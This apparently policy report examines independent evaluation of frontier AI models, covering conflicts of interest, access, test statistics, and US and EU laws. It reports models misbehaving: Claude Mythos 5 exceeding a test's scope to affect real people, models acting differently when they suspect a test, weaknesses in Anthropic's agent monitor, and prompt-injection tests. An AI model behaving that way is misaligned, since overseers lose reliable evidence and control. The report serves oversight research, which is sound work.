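Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings. Before 1974, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in larger fees. The timing is hard to explain without the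 change in who paid, although the higher ratings were not necessarily wrong.

Issuers could also ask several agencies for a provisional view and hire the most generous one, much as a developer can test many variants on a leaderboard and publish the best. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to huge numbers of securities backed by home loans. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Payment by issuers only partly explains these ratings, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

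Credit rating agencies had long argued that their reputations would keep them honest, and AI evaluators can make the same argument. The argument is stronger for a non-profit whose only asset is its credibility than for a firm that earns most of its income from a few developers. Competition did not keep ratings reliable either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two gave higher and less informative ratings. More AI evaluators could have the same effect if developers choose among them. If a public body chooses, a larger pool makes it easier to avoid conflicts of interest and replace a poor performer.

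In 2010, the US Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system that would assign credit rating agencies to rate some securities. The commission reported in 2012 but did not adopt such a system. AI regulators have a better chance of setting up a similar system for evaluators now than after a large industry has come to depend on developers' fees.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

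An honest report protects nobody if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such reports. Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They extracted 1,120 findings and, using the developers' own published safety frameworks, classed 211 as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer.

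Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies addressed without announcing the fix or crediting the evaluator, and security teams often have good reasons to say little. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, 43% of the significant risks would have had no response. The study also depends on the researchers' judgement of what counts as proportionate. Its best-supported conclusion is that the public usually can't tell whether a company has acted. A commissioner can change that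 by requiring a written response from the company in the terms of the evaluation.

If a company adds a safeguard after an evaluator gets past the old one, the evaluator should also test the new one. Repeating the same attack shows only whether the company has blocked that attack, so the evaluator should try new attacks too. The original contract should include funding for this second round so that the company can't avoid it by refusing to pay.

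### A checklist for the appointment

The commissioner should settle these points before it approaches any evaluator, and publish them with the protocol.

- Eligibility: Exclude any organisation that a tested firm or its rival controls, or that has other significant business with either. Ask for every shareholding, donor and gift of computing power above a stated value. Require proof of skill in the field, such as past evaluations or a trial on a model with known weaknesses.
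- Assignment: Draw at random from the evaluators that qualify, after removing those with a conflict. The tested firm may object to an organisation or an individual in writing, on grounds of security or conflict of interest, but the commissioner decides.
- Payment: Pay a fixed fee from public money or a common fund, on delivery of a complete report whatever its findings. Include the cost of running the models, so that the evaluator doesn't need free use from the developer.
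- Cooling-off periods: Ask about jobs, consulting and job talks over the past four years, and about the close family of everyone on the team. Bar anyone who has worked for a tested firm or its rivals in the past two years from scoring answers or writing conclusions, though they can still advise. Bar the evaluator's staff from joining a tested firm for a year afterwards, and compensate them for it. These periods are a compromise, since longer ones would exclude much of a small field. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also provide for cool-off periods, so developers can hardly object to the principle.
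- Right to publish: Give the firm a fixed time, such as 30 days, to correct errors and request redactions on listed grounds. The commissioner should see the full text and rule on disputes. The published report should include the firm's response, and the disclosures that *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends, which cover the evaluator's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process and any outside review.
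- Rechecks: Have a second evaluator repeat the main result and a random sample of the others. Neither evaluator should know in advance which of the smaller results the commissioner will choose. Publish any difference that chance can't explain.
- Accreditation: Check that the certificate covers this kind of work, since approval to audit a company's management of AI says nothing about skill in testing models. Ask when the accreditation body last watched the evaluator at work. Where no suitable accreditation exists, have outside experts review the evaluator's methods.
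- Liability: Protect the evaluator from lawsuits over honest findings and reasonable methods. Hold it responsible for fraud, gross carelessness and leaks of test items or company secrets, and require insurance. If it were liable for any harm that a model later caused, no sensible evaluator would take the job.
- Removal: Let only the commissioner dismiss the evaluator, for reasons written into the contract, such as an undisclosed conflict, a leak or repeated failure in rechecks. Publish the reason. The evaluator must hand its records to a successor, so that a firm gains nothing by forcing a change halfway through.

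## Getting access and testing the model people use

Even an independent, skilled evaluator may test the wrong thing. It may have access only to a model's public version when the question is whether the company would notice misuse, or it may test a version that the company changes before release. Companies have mostly decided what outsiders can see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and that evaluators without existing ties to a company had limited access. Leading developers have given more outsiders access since then, but largely by invitation.

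### What each level of access can support

Developers safeguard a model by training it to refuse some requests and by adding separate filters that block certain requests or answers. An evaluator who uses the public interface sees only the combined effect, and testing many claims requires other kinds of access.

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | At default settings, the product refuses 97% of a set of harmful requests | The model could not help someone who got past the refusals |
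| Version without safeguards | The model fails at a dangerous task even when nothing makes it refuse | The safeguards on the public version work |
| Reasoning and logs | The model solved the tasks itself and did not look up the answers | The written reasoning shows everything that influenced the model |
| Weights | People who modify the model can easily remove its refusals | The company uses the model safely on its own systems |
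| Staff and internal records | The company's monitoring covers all its AI agents, and staff follow up the warnings | The records that the company withheld support the same conclusion |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. An evaluator that has them can run the model on its own computers, alter it and study its internal workings.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests have used an interface that lets programs send requests to a model. Such tests can't show how well a developer controls the AI agents it uses in its own research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. The attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so even a perfect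 test of the final version would have come too late.

A commissioner should therefore write down the claim before it negotiates access. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) does this for the risk that a model might secretly work against its developer. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

- Training did not reward such behaviour, which an evaluator can check only with training data and records.
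- Strong tests do not bring the behaviour out, which requires the model and enough computing power to test it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use, which requires the company's own logs.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it, which requires both the reasoning and the monitoring system.

An evaluator with unlimited use of the finished model could test the second claim thoroughly but would learn very little about the first or third.

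### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. Access produces evidence for a claim only when the evaluator can choose what to examine, has time to examine it, and could have found something that would prove the claim wrong.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early projects that show the difference. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. The claim was narrow, and the evaluator could test it directly. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had closer access to the company's systems than almost any outsider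 before them, but they could not check an explanation by questioning the model involved or directly examining the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Time is often the scarcer resource. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's own evaluators lack both the time and the model access for rigorous tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators whatever they ask for unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they must state. A commissioner should publish the refusals with the results, because an evaluation with no refusals can otherwise look identical to one with fifteen.

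### Conducting the test

#### Fixing and checking the version

For an open-weight model, the evaluator can identify the exact version tested by recording a hash of the weight files, the same kind of fingerprint used to protect test items. For a closed model, the evaluator needs a dated version name and the developer's written promise not to change the model, its filters or its general instructions during the test.

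After release, the evaluator should check that customers are getting the model it tested. It can buy ordinary accounts under names the developer won't recognise and rerun several hundred items. Some results will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because models vary from one run to the next. Suppose the evaluator runs the pre-release version twice on 500 items and gets a different result on 8% of them. If the public version differs from the first run on 9%, there is no sign of a switch, but chance would not plausibly explain a difference of 20%. The cause could still be a new filter or a lower default effort, so the evaluator should ask the developer about it before alleging a switch. The evaluator should use items it is about to retire, because the check exposes them to the developer's systems a second time.

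#### Repeating runs and keeping the failures

An evaluator can easily miss rare behaviour by running a test only once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations. If the true rate is 21%, an evaluator would miss the behaviour in a single run about four times out of five, and would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Even after 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

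The filters were off in this test, as they should be for measuring ability, but the institute had also left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. It has since ended that practice. An evaluator that removes a model's safeguards has to supply its own containment and should confirm that it works before the first run.

The evaluator should keep the full record of every run, including those that crashed or were stopped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily problems can otherwise go unnoticed. An outside partner had built tests for Claude models that were supposed to run without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. It discovered that it had missed a set of records only when it was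 collecting material requested by METR, an outside evaluator. That set contained a fourth case, from months earlier. A wider search, of 481 million records, found no others as serious.

#### Corrections and retests

A developer should be able to correct factual mistakes in a draft, because outsiders do get things wrong. But it may also change its own evidence in response to a review, so that the published criticism no longer seems to fit. METR has handled this well. Its May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report found, among other faults, that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, explained the differences and recommended the original to readers. METR (2026) had done the same in March with two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

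A test result applies to one version in one set-up, and should lapse when either changes. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that evaluation should be continuous and that existing US public law gives agencies the authority to require this. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments inside companies, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Repeating a whole evaluation after each small update would be too expensive, so a commissioner could require a short check each time and a full retest after a major change. But short checks detect only large changes. If the old and new versions differ on 20 of 200 items, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 2.2 points, and a 2-point fall in safety would usually go undetected.

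### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Most of these difficulties disappear with an open-weight model, because evaluators can test it without the developer's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about its methods.

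CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran them on its own servers. Developers often serve a compressed version of a model to save money, so CAISI tested the compressed version that Z.ai appears to offer customers, using the company's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check, without relying on the company's cooperation, that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake was lowering the model's scores.

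The main comparison covers nine tests of ability and four other models. The table gives percentage scores and standard errors for the six tests outside mathematics.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no result | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
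| PortBench (software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

CAISI used the Rasch model to combine results from 15 tests and 35 models. It concluded that GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber ability. It also judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. The caution is justified because chance could explain every difference between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro where the table gives margins of error for both. The three mathematics tests were too easy to distinguish between the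 models, which all scored 95% or more. The set-up also affected scores on these tests, which were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, mainly because of results on PortBench, a private test it had written itself, which involves translating software between programming languages. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 31, but by only 12 on the public SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already abandoned. On the Rasch scale, the distance between the two models is almost the same on both tests, at about 0.8, so the larger point gap on PortBench does not by itself show that GLM-5.2 had trained on the public items. GLM-5.2's distance from GPT-5.5 grows from 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified to 1.6 on PortBench, but this could mean that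 GPT-5.5 is good at translating code. CAISI does not accuse Z.ai of training on the public items, and these scores would not prove that it had.

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the public tests, which helps protect against political bias when a government tests a rival country's model. PortBench lacks this protection because only CAISI has seen its items. The finding most damaging to Z.ai's claim rests largely on those items, so a third-party audit would make it more persuasive.

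CAISI tested ability and safeguards separately. It turned off the American models' filters to measure what they could do, then restored them to measure what the public versions would refuse. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten requests to develop working attacks when no bad intent was stated. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

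Another test hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an AI agent would follow them. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2, so an evaluator that tried only those would have reported a perfect result. But when CAISI used software to search for new attacks suited to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

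CAISI tested all the models with their trained refusals in place, although users of an open-weight model can remove them. It acknowledges that its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. CAISI had complete access to the weights, but it could not learn from them or from its tests how Z.ai trained the model or what the company knew about its dangers.

### Contracts that limit testing or publication

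Software companies have long used contracts to control what outsiders publish. In the 1980s, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin published tests in which Oracle's database performed badly. Oracle then changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without permission, and other database companies copied the clause. An AI developer's ordinary terms can have a similar effect without mentioning benchmarks. If those terms forbid bypassing safeguards, a researcher who tests the safeguards risks losing their account or being sued.

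Evaluators who work with the developer's consent face different limits, such as a company veto over publication. A veto distorts the public record even if the company never uses it, because readers see only the reviews the company allowed and can't know how many it blocked. According to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis published by the six METR employees it has embedded since October 2026.

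A right to redact is easier to justify, since a report could expose a security hole or a customer's data. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants companies to narrow their non-disclosure agreements, because a broad agreement can stop an evaluator from discussing matters that no one would have redacted. At a minimum, the contract should let the evaluator disclose that material was redacted and whether its conclusions depend on that material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement. A commissioner could require one in every report, since it takes only a sentence.

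Researchers who have no agreement with a developer need legal protection. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US government's NTIA recognised that independent evaluators will sometimes need access to AI systems. The experts at Stanford HAI's workshop went further and called for legal protection. One option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who test a system in good faith and follow set conditions, such as reporting serious flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge computer security researchers who act in good faith. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing a researcher's account, so a safe harbour for AI research would have to bind developers too. It should also depend on what researchers do rather than who employs them, or companies would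 again be choosing who tests their systems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

CAISI ran every test itself and saw nothing from inside the company. By contrast, METR's October 2026 paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Anthropic concluded in the report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk that those models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend.

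METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

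That last finding matters most to a commissioner. Even a careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, because the relevant examples were missing. No single piece of the withheld material need have been false or misleading. Anyone relying on a redacted report should therefore ask whether an outsider has compared it with the full version.

The review also has limits. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. They assessed the company's evidence without collecting any of their own, so they could find weaknesses in the argument but not measure the risk. Their agreement will also soon be out of date. If the risk was low because the models had limited abilities, it has to be reassessed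 for each more capable model.

Just over two weeks later, METR published a second assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR had far more access this time but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models of July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

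Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a laboratory speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that is the kind of evidence readers would most want to see. A second evaluator with the same access could tell the public whether it agrees with METR's interpretation without revealing the evidence.

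### When a model recognises the test

Even an evaluator with full access may not see how a model behaves in ordinary use, because models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

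In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43% of the records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company reports little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A regulator needs to know the size of that change, because a model that always suspects a test but behaves the same way regardless poses no problem for the evaluator.

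Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 safety cases and the model behaves badly in 12 of them (1.2%). In 960 cases the model considered that it might be in a test, and it behaved badly in ten (1.0%). In the other 40 it behaved badly in two (5%). If real users see the behaviour the model shows when it doesn't suspect a test, the relevant figure is 5%, and with only 40 cases the 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. The 5% is also uncertain because the 40 cases may differ from the rest in other ways, and because the model may sometimes suspect a test without showing it.

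Awareness of a test weakens good results more than bad ones, because a model may behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK test in which Mythos 5 had affected real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were part of the simulation. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

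Newer models did better in these tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Until someone separates the two explanations, a regulator should not treat a rising safety score as proof of a safer model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

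Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American laboratory tests because their software recognised the test and reduced emissions. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The same remedy applies to AI models, even if no one programmed them to behave differently in tests. The evaluator should compare test results with a sample of records from ordinary use, which usually only the developer holds. Those records contain customers' private conversations, so the contract should let the evaluator search them on the developer's premises, with names removed, and take away only the counts.

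## Using the results in safety regulation

A safety regulator with a sound test result must still decide whether to make the developer disclose the result, order more tests, require extra safeguards, delay the release or refuse it. The right choice depends on how likely the result is to be wrong and on whether responding too strictly or too leniently would do more damage.

### What a result can trigger

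Suppose a regulator screens 200 new models for the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, and ten of them have it. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, which is nine dangerous models and 19 harmless ones. If the regulator blocked the release of every flagged model, about two-thirds of the blocked models would be harmless.

The flag is still informative, because 32% of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The obvious next step is to give the flagged models a second test with different items. If this test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 81% of the models that fail both are dangerous. But two evaluators may misjudge a model for the same reason, which would make the real figure lower.

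Each response suits a different kind of result:

- Disclosure suits almost any result, good or bad, apart from details that would help an attacker.
- Further tests suit a result that is surprising, close to the pass mark or based on very few runs.
- Added safeguards suit a confirmed danger that the developer can contain, for example by offering the riskiest features only to vetted customers. The evaluator then has to test the safeguards too.
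- Delay suits a danger that shrinks with time. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, a few weeks may be enough to fix the worst ones.
- Refusal suits a severe danger that no safeguard has contained. It matters most for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

### Which mistake costs more

Delaying a harmless model costs its developer sales and its users whatever good it would have done. Releasing a dangerous one may cost lives. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the harm that a delay would prevent and *C* the cost of delaying a harmless model, the regulator should delay when:

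*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If delaying a model would cost $200 million and could prevent $20 billion in harm, the regulator should delay it whenever the chance that it is dangerous is above about 1%. If the delay could prevent only $1 billion in harm, the threshold rises to about 17%. A delay may also prevent less harm than it seems to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* points out that other models may soon match the hacking abilities of the ones the government tests. In that case, delaying one model mainly gives people time to prepare.

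The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, similarly treats a model's risk as acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Under this test, a large enough estimate of the benefits could justify a substantial chance of mass deaths. Developers know most about those benefits and have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

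The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, while for most other products the authorities must show that something is wrong. AI laws mostly follow the second approach. But the developer holds the training records and usage logs, so a regulator may be unable to prove a danger that those records would reveal. A reasonable compromise would leave the burden on the regulator until testing finds that a model has a dangerous ability, and then require the developer to prove that its safeguards work.

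Deadlines can shift the burden too. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) says that a June 2026 executive order lets companies voluntarily give the US government access to new models for thirty days before release. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when this period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it ends. The article proposes a maximum period, after which the developer may release the model.

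That rule would stop officials from delaying a model indefinitely, perhaps for political reasons, but it would also let a model pass because its evaluation was slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. OpenAI would require evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, before release, but CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. A fairer rule would pause the deadline while the evaluator waited for information from the developer, and would allow one extension with published reasons.

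### What 300 clean trials prove

An evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If it were 0.5%, the chance would be 22%, so a clean run would not be surprising. The highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

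A model that passes all 300 trials could still fail in about 1% of cases, or up to 10,000 times in a million similar uses. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero. For other numbers of trials without a failure, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit on the failure rate applies only to conversations similar to the trials. If the trials were all harmful requests and only one real conversation in 10,000 contains such a request, a million conversations would include about 100 of them, and a 1% failure rate would mean about one failure. The limit also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials were ten rewordings of each of 30 requests, and the model treated every rewording alike, the evaluator would have only 30 independent trials, and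 the limit would be 9.5%.

To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, an evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 cost roughly $10 per task at maximum effort on the Intelligence Index. At that price, testing one version of one model would cost about $30 million.

Even three million trials without a failure would not prove a system safe against someone trying to cause harm, because attackers look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random, and they keep trying. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts gives a person who makes 1,000 attempts a 63% chance of getting through. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, so even a large test may leave out the use that causes a disaster.

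For rare, severe harms, a regulator therefore needs other evidence. The most useful is a test of whether the model can perform the dangerous task with its safeguards off. If it can't, the safeguards' failure rate hardly matters. If it can, the developer needs several layers of protection, and the evaluator can test each one.

If a filter stops all 300 harmful requests in one test, and a separate monitoring system catches all 300 in another, each could still miss 1% of such requests. If they fail independently, both miss the same request at most about once in 10,000, a far lower rate than 300 trials of the whole system could establish. But one trick, such as writing the request in code, might defeat both, and the combined rate could then be as high as 1%. The evaluator should therefore test the monitoring system on requests that get past the filter. The regulator also needs reports of real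 incidents and near misses after release, since only these cover uses that nobody thought to test.

### The laws and bills compared

The American state laws mostly make developers publish their own assessments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report for each new model. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the transparency reports cover third-party evaluations, but a developer that used none can disclose that. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

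| Law or proposal | Who evaluates | Who chooses the evaluator | What the public sees | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The developer, or the Commission for official tests | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | More safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
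| California's SB 53 | The developer; outside evaluation is optional | The developer | Safety framework, summary of risk assessments, extent of outside involvement | No power to block; fines of up to $1 million for breaking disclosure rules or the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer; outside evaluation is optional | The developer | Much the same as in California | No power to block; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
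| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An auditor and, for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | The developer | Summary and redacted report | Written response; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's June 2026 proposals | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | The developer | Test summaries, safety framework, regular risk reports | Government can block or deter release |

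The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers of any law in the table. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to run its own tests, and can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. They do not need one if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They also do not need one if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and find nobody qualified. A developer using this second exception still assesses the risk itself, but must take the extra uncertainty into account. The exception could become a loophole if few evaluators exist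 or if a developer's security terms deter them.

#### A bad result under the FRONTIER Act

The main American bills would go further than the state laws. The IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* traces the bills' audits to Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits, unlike the California and New York laws. A federal draft of June 2026 called for audits every six months. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft would require auditors to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the authorities, but the requirements would expire after three years.

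The US House of Representatives bill followed in July, with two levels of outside review. A large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer would also hire a verifier, licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The verifier would report to the official and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hide a bad report.

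The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will carry out the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The official could review redactions that looked too broad. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

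The bill's fines, up to $1 million a day, apply to a developer that fails to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but not to one that only receives a bad assessment. The official could write regulations that make corrective action compulsory.

The developer's right to choose its verifier creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. The bill counters this mainly through licensing. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That gives it a good reason to report faults. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if their work was careless, so the threat works only if the official is willing to revoke licences. Revoking one would be hard if the market had only two or three verifiers.

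In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for independent verifiers, compares their work under the June draft to an independent crash test. The July bill doesn't guarantee independent testing. Verifiers must propose benchmarks and methods to get a licence, but a lenient official might let them rely mostly on the developer's own test results. To prevent this, regulations would have to require verifiers to test the models themselves.

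#### Anthropic's two positions

In June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also argued that federal law should override state laws only in a "surgical" way. The draft bill it circulated in Congress in October was weaker. According to The Next Web's report on the leaked text, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. In an emergency, this could matter more than any other difference between the two texts. Anthropic said that the October draft's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

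None of these federal proposals is law, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. In September, Semafor judged that only a different bill, from Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, had a realistic chance of passing by then. The text of that bill was not yet public.

### The White House accord

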